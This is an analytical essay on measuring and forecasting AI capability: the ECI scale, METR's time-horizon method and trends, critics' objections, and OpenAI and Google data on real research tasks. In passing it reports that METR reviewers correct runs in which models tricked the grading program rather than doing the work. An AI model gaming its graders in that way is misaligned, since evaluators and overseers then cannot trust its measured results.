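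ARC-AGI separates models in this range more clearly but saturates sooner. The formula converts a score of 95 percent on ARC-AGI to an ability of about 159, and 99 percent to about 167. A few faulty questions could therefore move a model's estimated ability by several points if Epoch relied on that test alone.

### Why the index has no mark for superintelligence

Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was built around the freezing and boiling points of water. It could have chosen other numbers, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 1,000 to every ability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged. Zero therefore doesn't mean no ability, and a model at 150 isn't 15 percent more capable than one at 130.

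The meaning of a 10-point gain in ECI depends on the test. Such a gain multiplies the ratio of success to failure by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes charts that convert it into expected scores.

The calculation doesn't include people, so no point on the scale stands for a typical adult or a leading expert. Adding them is difficult because people and models have different strengths. Most people do almost perfectly on the early ARC puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. Researchers call this uneven profile jagged ability. No single ranking of the two tests by difficulty can fit both people and those models. The formula also assumes that scores in every field follow the same kind of curve, and there is no strong reason why coding and chess puzzles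 should.

The scale is least informative at the top. A model with an ability of 200 should score about 98.7 percent on WeirdML, and one with an ability of 250 above 99.9 percent, but ordinary errors in the test would hide the difference. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. A system that scored above 90 percent on all 41 benchmarks would therefore get no ECI until someone wrote harder tests.

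## Extending the trend in task length

In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, a measure based on human working time, which Epoch's index doesn't use. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50 or 80 percent. Hours are easier to picture than index points, and a reader can extend the trend to estimate when AI might manage a month's or a year's work. *AI 2027* and many later forecasts depend on such extrapolation.

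### How METR finds a model's horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, combined a set of machine-learning research problems called RE-Bench, a broader set of software tasks called HCAST, and 66 new short tasks. The short ones are single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One of the harder tasks, which takes a person about eight hours, is to rewrite part of a program for a graphics chip so that the program tests trading strategies faster. All the tasks have a clear goal and a result that a program can grade.

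METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and try to finish quickly. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people needed 2, 4 and 8 hours, METR would count the task as 4 hours long instead of 4.7. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

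Next, the model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the grading program instead of doing the work, and they correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the ECI, but it runs along the logarithm of human time, so the step from 1 hour to 2 counts the same as the step from 10 hours to 20. One way to write it is:

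Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

- t is the time that a skilled person needs for the task.
- H is the model's 50 percent horizon. When t equals H, the chance of success is 1/2.
- k is the steepness of the curve. A higher k means that success falls faster as tasks get longer.

The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 percent chance of success. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has horizons of about 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent. A curve through both points has a k of about 0.6. On that curve, doubling the task length from 12 hours to 24 lowers the model's chance of success from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

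A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. It is often misread as the time a model can work alone, but AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon also fails many shorter tasks and completes some longer ones, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the measure as the longest task a model can complete. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

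The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up.

### The record since 2019

Most of the figures below come from Lee's April 2026 article. The last is METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. In January 2026, METR re-estimated many older models with a larger set of tasks, which is why GPT-5 appears here at about 3 hours.

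| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's estimate) | At least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the pace might have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. METR (2026) then released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the new one. The difference came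 from the tasks and the testing software, so a change of about a month in the doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that the pace of AI progress has changed.

METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented tests of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at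 scoring philosophical arguments.

The main estimate in METR's 2025 paper was a doubling every seven months, but Newsroom America says METR's original chart showed a doubling every four. Using four months as the long-run rate shortens the projected time to any future milestone by more than 40 percent.

Increasing task length tenfold may not always add the same amount of difficulty. METR's curve treats going from 3 minutes to 30 the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and used a flexible curve to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with task length. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the 26 systems they studied, so the first tenfold increase was much easier than the second.

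This could have made earlier progress look more impressive than it was, because the frontier moved from 4 to 40 minutes between GPT-4 and o1. It doesn't explain the rapid growth since then. The horizon grew tenfold in about 21 months between those two models, and then eighteenfold in about 14 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, on tasks where extra length did make the work harder.

### How far the human times can be wrong

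A model's time horizon is only as accurate as the human task times used to calculate it. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background an employee would have. If an employee would need 6 hours for a task that METR lists at 12, the model's horizon measured in employee hours is also shorter.

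An error in the human times affects the horizon much more than the trend. If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would also be doubled, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation with several assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the assumed error was as large as the differences between individual people. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

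A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size would shift a forecast by four months at a fast pace and eight or nine months at the old one. The forecast could be further off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

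### Why the newest models have such wide intervals

Locating a model's 50 percent point requires tasks that it usually fails, and METR has been running out of them. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). Even after the January expansion, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. METR (2026) noted in March that none of the roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

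Suppose two models have the same k as Opus 4.6, but one has a true horizon of 40 hours and the other has a true horizon of 400. On ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours, the formula predicts about six successes for the first model and between eight and nine for the second. Luck could easily hide that difference. Only much longer tasks would separate the two models clearly.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on individual tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the estimate is now 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which would be more than a year of progress at one doubling every 105 days. David Rein, a co-author of the original paper, wrote that the measurement is "extremely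 noisy."

METR (2026) explains that the uncertainty about two models' relative performance is a bit smaller than their separate intervals suggest, because both models attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy task tends to raise both estimates. For example, the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, but this overstates the doubt about which model is better. METR still sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

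Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of work to make. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says the timings for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years and are still incomplete. METR can estimate how long people would take on a task instead of timing them, but the horizon then depends more on guesses about human speed.

### From 16 hours to a working year

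A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16 hours that METR estimated for Mythos Preview. The horizon has to double about seven times to reach a year, since seven doublings multiply it by 128. The next table repeats the calculation from both ends of the interval and at three rates. The slowest rate is the original doubling time of seven months, and the middle one is the 131 days from Time Horizon 1.1. The fastest is a doubling every 105 days, or about elevenfold growth in a year, which is close to the pace of the latest models.

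| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 105 days each | At 131 days each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 2.3 years | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |

Counting from May 2026, these dates run from November 2027 to December 2030. The central estimate gives May 2028 at the fast rate and mid-2030 at the slow one. The rate affects the date more than the starting horizon does, even though the highest starting horizon is more than six times the lowest. To judge a date based on this chart, a reader therefore first needs to know which doubling time the forecaster used and which years it came from.

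An earlier case shows why one new model's result can't establish how fast task length is growing. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours in August 2025, doubling every seven months would give about 5.4 hours by February 2026, and doubling every 131 days would give about 8. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was well above both figures, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes them. The evidence for faster growth comes from the whole series of models, and the latest result adds little to it.

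Extrapolations from the chart now predict month-long software tasks about two years sooner than they first did. The 2025 paper projected that AI would manage such tasks within about five years if its results carried over to real work. In April 2026 Lee, using a doubling time of six or seven months, expected 40-hour tasks in 2027 and 160-hour tasks, about a month of work, in 2028. The date moved mainly because the horizon grew faster than the original trend between the two forecasts.

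By early December 2026, seven months after the Mythos estimate, the horizon should have reached 32 hours at the slow rate and about 64 at the fast one. Both figures exceed the 30-hour limit of METR's spring tasks, so those tasks could no longer show which rate was right.

METR also compared different shapes of trend and found that, for models released up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It doesn't use a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate the limit. That is a sensible reason for not choosing a limit, but it isn't evidence that no limit exists.

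### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why AI agents fail at long tasks. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and its 50 percent horizon is a half-life:

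Chance of success = 0.5^(t / H)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 64 percent of the time on two-hour tasks and 41 percent of the time on four-hour tasks. Ord found that this pattern fitted METR's early results well, which suggests that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them.

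The model also predicts the 80 percent horizon. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives t / H = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, where ln is the natural logarithm. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent should have one of about 3 hours and 50 minutes at 80 percent. METR's estimate of the 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes. The next table adds three earlier models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR estimated the horizons of these three models with its original set of tasks.

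| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | Any | | 32% |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 720 minutes | 70 minutes | 10% |

The 50 percent horizon tripled between o3 and Opus 4.5, while the 80 percent horizon grew by only about a third. Anyone who followed only the 50 percent horizon in 2025 would have thought dependable performance was improving much faster than it was. Both horizons then grew by a factor of about two and a half with Opus 4.6. METR says the two trends are very similar over the long run, and the 2025 divergence was too brief and noisy to refute that.

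A low ratio could mean that a model can't do certain tasks at all, however short they are, rather than that it is erratic. If a model always failed 15 percent of tasks at every length and had a constant failure rate on the others, its 80 percent horizon would be about 11 percent of its 50 percent horizon, very close to the ratio for Opus 4.6. METR's results for GPT-5, which always failed a third of the tasks near its horizon, make this explanation plausible. Such a model is less of a problem for a user than one that fails at random, provided the user can learn which tasks not to give it.

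Another possible reason is that newer models recover from more of their mistakes. On a 30-hour task, a constant failure rate with a 12-hour half-life gives an 18 percent chance of success, while the curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 37 percent. Ord noticed that people's success also fell more slowly than his model predicted, and suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors. But METR has the fewest tasks at the long end of the curve, so the evidence for better recovery is weak.

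Reaching a task length of one working year takes longer at an 80 percent success rate. Going from 70 minutes to 2,000 hours requires about 10.7 doublings. Counting from February 2026, task length would reach 2,000 hours in early 2029 if it doubles every 105 days, and in spring 2032 if it doubles every seven months.

### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about rapid AI progress, responded to the Mythos estimate in May 2026 in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He called the 50 percent level arbitrary and argued that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI. Some commentators had said that Mythos had "broken" the chart because it could do nearly everything METR had prepared. Marcus replied that METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80 percent success, and more at 95 percent.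 He also pointed out that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years, and that the chart doesn't show whether a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

METR chose 50 percent partly because it is easier to measure. Estimating a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. If 2 tasks in 100 had broken grading programs, even a perfect model would score 98 percent and appear to have no 99 percent horizon. Marcus is right that nobody has good data at such high success rates. METR expects the trend there to resemble the trends at lower rates, but that is an extrapolation.

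Another reply is that a model with a 50 percent success rate can be very useful if its work is easy to check. Suppose a job would take a person 12 hours, and the person has to redo half of the model's attempts from scratch. If checking each attempt takes an hour, the person spends an average of 7 hours per job. If checking takes 7 hours, the average is 13, which is longer than doing the job without the model.

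Repeated attempts help less than a 50 percent success rate suggests. If the model had even odds on every task, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. But if it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third and has even odds on the rest, five attempts raise its overall success rate only from 50 to about 66 percent. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt succeeded.

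People fail at long tasks too, and some commentators think models should be compared with people's actual success rates. A contributor to the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that by Claude 4.5, success declined with task length about as gradually for models as for METR's human participants. When two curves are almost parallel, tiny errors can move the point where they cross very far, so a figure like the title's (about 840,000 years) isn't a usable forecast. But the comparison does weaken the idea that long tasks expose a defect specific to AI.

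Marcus has the better argument about what today's models can be trusted to do unsupervised. An employer who needs 95 percent reliability learns very little from a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability. His objection is weaker against the trend, because the horizon at 80 percent reliability has also been growing, though from a much lower starting point.

### A working year is still not superintelligence

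METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while superintelligence has to cover virtually all intellectual work. When METR compared fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about three to four years at the seven-month rate. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, task length doesn't always predict difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success on the freelance programming jobs in SWE-Lancer and their price, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the chart greatly overstates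 what AI can do in companies' own research.

The human standard is also far lower than in most definitions of superintelligence. A horizon of one working year means an even chance of finishing what one skilled newcomer could do in that time, whereas the smallest group of experts in DeepMind's definition would put in 100,000 such years. If the two measures were on the same scale, the horizon would have to double almost 17 more times to match that group, which would take nearly five years at the fast rate and nearly ten at the slow one. The measures aren't quite comparable, because a large group can divide its work and METR counts only work that can't be split so easily, but the calculation still shows that a one-year horizon falls far short of DeepMind's definition.

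Turner forecasts superintelligence between October 2027 and April 2028. Extending the same trend from 16 hours in May 2026 gives a horizon of roughly 500 to 1,700 hours in those months at the fast rate, and 90 to 160 hours at the slow rate. For Turner to be right, AI would have to improve faster than either rate implies or gain abilities that the horizon doesn't measure, and it would have to do so in nearly every field.

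A time horizon can also miss superhuman ability. No person had proved the Riemann hypothesis before Claude and Alpöge did, so METR would have no human completion time for it and couldn't plot the most impressive result of 2026 on its chart.

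## Comparing test results with real work

If METR's tasks resemble ordinary work, a model with a 16-hour time horizon should finish about half the jobs an employer gives it that take a person two working days. An employer can check this by measuring the model's time horizon on real jobs, at the same 50% success rate. If the two figures differ, a forecaster would need to find out why before using either.

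If the gap between benchmark results and real work stays proportionally the same, it only delays the forecast. For example, if the task length measured in real work is always a tenth of that measured on the benchmark, real work lags by about 3.3 doublings. That lag is roughly one year if task length doubles every 105 days, and nearly two if it doubles every seven months. A widening gap weakens a claim that superintelligence is near even more, because the benchmark then overstates the pace of progress as well as the current level.

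### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI published the first detailed data of this kind on 6 September 2026, in the report that announced its automated research intern, and updated them on 18 November. The tasks are requests that people in its research organization gave to coding agents during normal work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. These estimates are less certain than METR's human times, most of which come from people who did the tasks. The September chart left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

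OpenAI's November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to OpenAI's September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months. If that was still true in October, and if both reports counted success in the same way, the 35 percent of tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of all the successes, and agents would have finished more than 70 percent in total, with or without help. The total is the right figure for judging whether AI can speed up a company's staff, but a claim that AI can replace them needs to rely on the 35 percent.

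The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Some of the figures below come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
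| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose a team's agents succeed 52 percent of the time when their work is split equally between monitoring and code for running models. If the team changes the mix to 80 percent monitoring, the same agents succeed 68 percent of the time. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its gains, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) noted.

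One sign of improvement that doesn't depend on the classifier is that OpenAI's researchers have been posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. The company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments also saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. These declines fit the high success rate on technical questions, but they don't show that the agents' answers are better than a colleague's, since people may also prefer agents because they answer immediately.

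Running time is a much poorer measure of ability. The August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday includes the running time of agents that other agents started, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. By October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, but success on 2-to-4-hour tasks only doubled between March and October. Judged by running time, the agents would have seemed to improve several times faster than they did.

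### Google's data and Naam's argument

Google DeepMind published similar data in October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model. The report assesses how far AI has automated Google's own research. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. Some components were being automated, but people remained involved.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used November data from Google and OpenAI to support his criticism of METR's chart and others like it. He calculated that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

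The benchmark figures in this comparison are estimates. METR had not measured the newest models on enough long tasks, so Naam used a rule of thumb to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent horizon has roughly doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. Applying the rule to newer models assumes this relationship still holds.

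The difference between 9 and 16 minutes doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents are better. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, but describes no such adjustment to Google's. The models may also differ. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, considered Argon a substantial advance for Google but was not tempted to use it instead of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

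METR had expected that an expert in a particular field might do its test tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed, and the *AI 2027* forecasters had warned that results at work could be very different. Naam doesn't accuse either group of hiding the problem. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the trend would still lead, in under a decade, to agents that could do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the paper's measurements were off by a factor of 10. Naam points out that factors of 33 and 41 are much larger than 10.

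### What could explain a gap of 33 times

METR's contractors lacked an employee's background, so a researcher who knows a system well could be much faster. If that researcher is a full ten times faster, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI falls from about 9 hours to 53 minutes, and the gap shrinks from 33 times to about 3. For Google it shrinks from 41 times to about 4. This correction is right only if OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows the system. OpenAI describes them as the time a human would take, so the true correction could be much smaller.

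The size of the gap also depends on the success rate, and the logistic formula behind METR's horizons gives a rough idea of how much. If the tasks in OpenAI's two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, then a curve through the October results gives a success rate of 50 percent at 2.2 hours and 80 percent at 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because he adjusted the data and this calculation doesn't.

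Extending METR's trend from 16 hours in May gives a 50 percent horizon of 26 to 44 hours in October. That is 12 to 20 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI, while the gap at 80 percent is 33-fold. A tenfold difference in human speed would explain most of the gap at 50 percent but would leave a factor of three at 80 percent. The remaining gap is mainly due to reliability, because agents fail too many short tasks at work.

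Some of those failures may come from bad requests. METR gives its models clear goals, while a busy researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible. Suppose a tenth of all requests are impossible. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of the others then succeeds on 72 percent overall. The October curve reaches 72 percent at 32 minutes, so the agent's 80 percent horizon on possible requests would be 32 minutes, not the measured 16. A small share of bad requests can thus halve the measured horizon. Naam made this kind of correction and found that his main conclusions held under a range of assumptions.

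Removing every ambiguous request from the data would be an overcorrection, because it would make the agents look better by excluding something they are bad at. Dealing with vague requests is part of most jobs, and a good colleague asks a question or works out what the other person probably wants. Evaluators should remove only the requests that a capable person would also have failed.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and this can raise or lower the success rate. Someone who learns that agents write poor code for a certain system will stop asking them to, which raises the rate. But as agents improve, people also trust them with harder tasks of the same length, which lowers it. METR avoids both effects by giving every model the same tasks.

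The AI classifier can make mistakes in both directions too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such errors, the real success rate is lower than OpenAI's figure. It could also count a useful partial result as a failure. OpenAI could measure how often each mistake happens by having engineers grade a few hundred randomly chosen sessions without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

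Benchmark results can also depend heavily on how attempts are scored. METR's standard method gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. That method counts an attempt as a failure if METR flagged it. Leaving the flagged attempts out raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it above 270, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference nearly as large as the gap Naam found at OpenAI.

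Naam is right that a time horizon measured on METR's tasks is not the length of job an employer can hand to an AI. His claim that the charts are wrong is too strong if he means that METR mismeasured what it set out to measure. But many people do use the charts wrongly, including those who read a 40-hour horizon as a working week of AI labour.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's second argument matters more for forecasts. He found that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap is widening. Fitting the same rough curve to OpenAI's March figures gives some support for this, but only at the higher success rate.

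| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

In OpenAI's data, task length at a 50 percent success rate doubled about every five months, between the fast and slow rates on METR's benchmark. Task length at 80 percent hardly changed, whereas METR's 80 percent horizon rose from 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview within a few months. The OpenAI data suggest that agents are taking on longer work about as fast as the benchmark implies, but are becoming reliable on short work much more slowly.

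The 80 percent figures in the table are less reliable because they extend a curve based on tasks of 2 to 8 hours down to 15-minute tasks. This pattern could also appear if researchers started giving agents many awkward little jobs that they used to do themselves, since success on short tasks would then stay low even as the agents improved. OpenAI could settle the question by saving several hundred real requests, with their files and tools, and giving the same set to each new model.

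The 80 percent row is more relevant to forecasts of AI working without supervision. At that row's growth rate of 1.3 times in seven months, reaching even an eight-hour day would take about eight years. This isn't a forecast, because two uncertain points can't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that AI will do long tasks reliably as soon as it is able to do them.

### Making the tests more like work

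METR could also narrow the gap by using more realistic tasks. Witkin quotes METR's list of ways in which the original tasks differed from real ones. A program could score every task, so there was little need for value judgements. No task involved working or competing with other agents. Few required the model to use a limited resource efficiently. Mistakes had serious consequences in very few of the tasks, whereas a person who deletes a customer's records at work can't start the task again.

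Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. The growth in 50 percent task length at OpenAI is close to the growth on METR's tasks, although it comes from only a few data points. This similarity would be surprising if METR's tasks had nothing to do with real work. The list is much better evidence against using the benchmark to estimate how much work AI can do today.

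The open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests in November are a step in this direction. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America, the main question is how far progress on work that a computer can check carries over to work that it can't. Companies have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve models at coding and mathematics. The method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

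Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He also said much more work is needed. The new tasks come from AI research, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of good judgement in medicine or management.

### Two tests of paid work

Other researchers have built tests from paid work, and the results depend heavily on what counts as success. OpenAI released one such test, GDPval, in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, at least as good as the expert's in just under 48 percent of comparisons.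 OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval, and its result was very different. It consists of 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. Half of them had taken the freelancers more than 11 hours. Reviewers compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent passed on 6 projects, or 2.5 percent.

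Late in 2025 a journalist could accurately have written either that AI matched professionals about half the time or that it could do one freelance job in 40. GDPval supplied the instructions and background files, and most of its tasks called for documents, slides or spreadsheets, which language models produce well. The freelance projects often required three-dimensional models, video or sound, and one broken file could make a project worthless to the client.

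OpenAI built GDPval and sells models that do well on it, so the Remote Labor Index is the more independent of the two. But the Remote Labor Index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as files, and leaves out jobs that involve dealing with customers or working in a team. These scores are about a year old and predate every model released in 2026, so they don't show that AI fails at freelance work today. Anyone who cites a newer score from either test should say which models it covers and whether the reviewers were comparing two pieces of work or deciding whether to accept one.

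### Measuring speed instead of success

A success rate doesn't show whether AI saves time, because people spend time writing requests and checking results. METR tested this in a trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

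The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI took them 119 with it, and they would have guessed about 80. Employees of AI companies could be wrong by a similar amount when they estimate how much faster AI makes them, though not necessarily in the same direction.

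METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took about 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

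METR thought these results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit. Many developers had come to depend on AI and didn't want to risk working without it. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back certain tasks. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

In an OpenAI poll of its own staff, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Another survey asked 101 people how much of their team's staff or computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of computing power.

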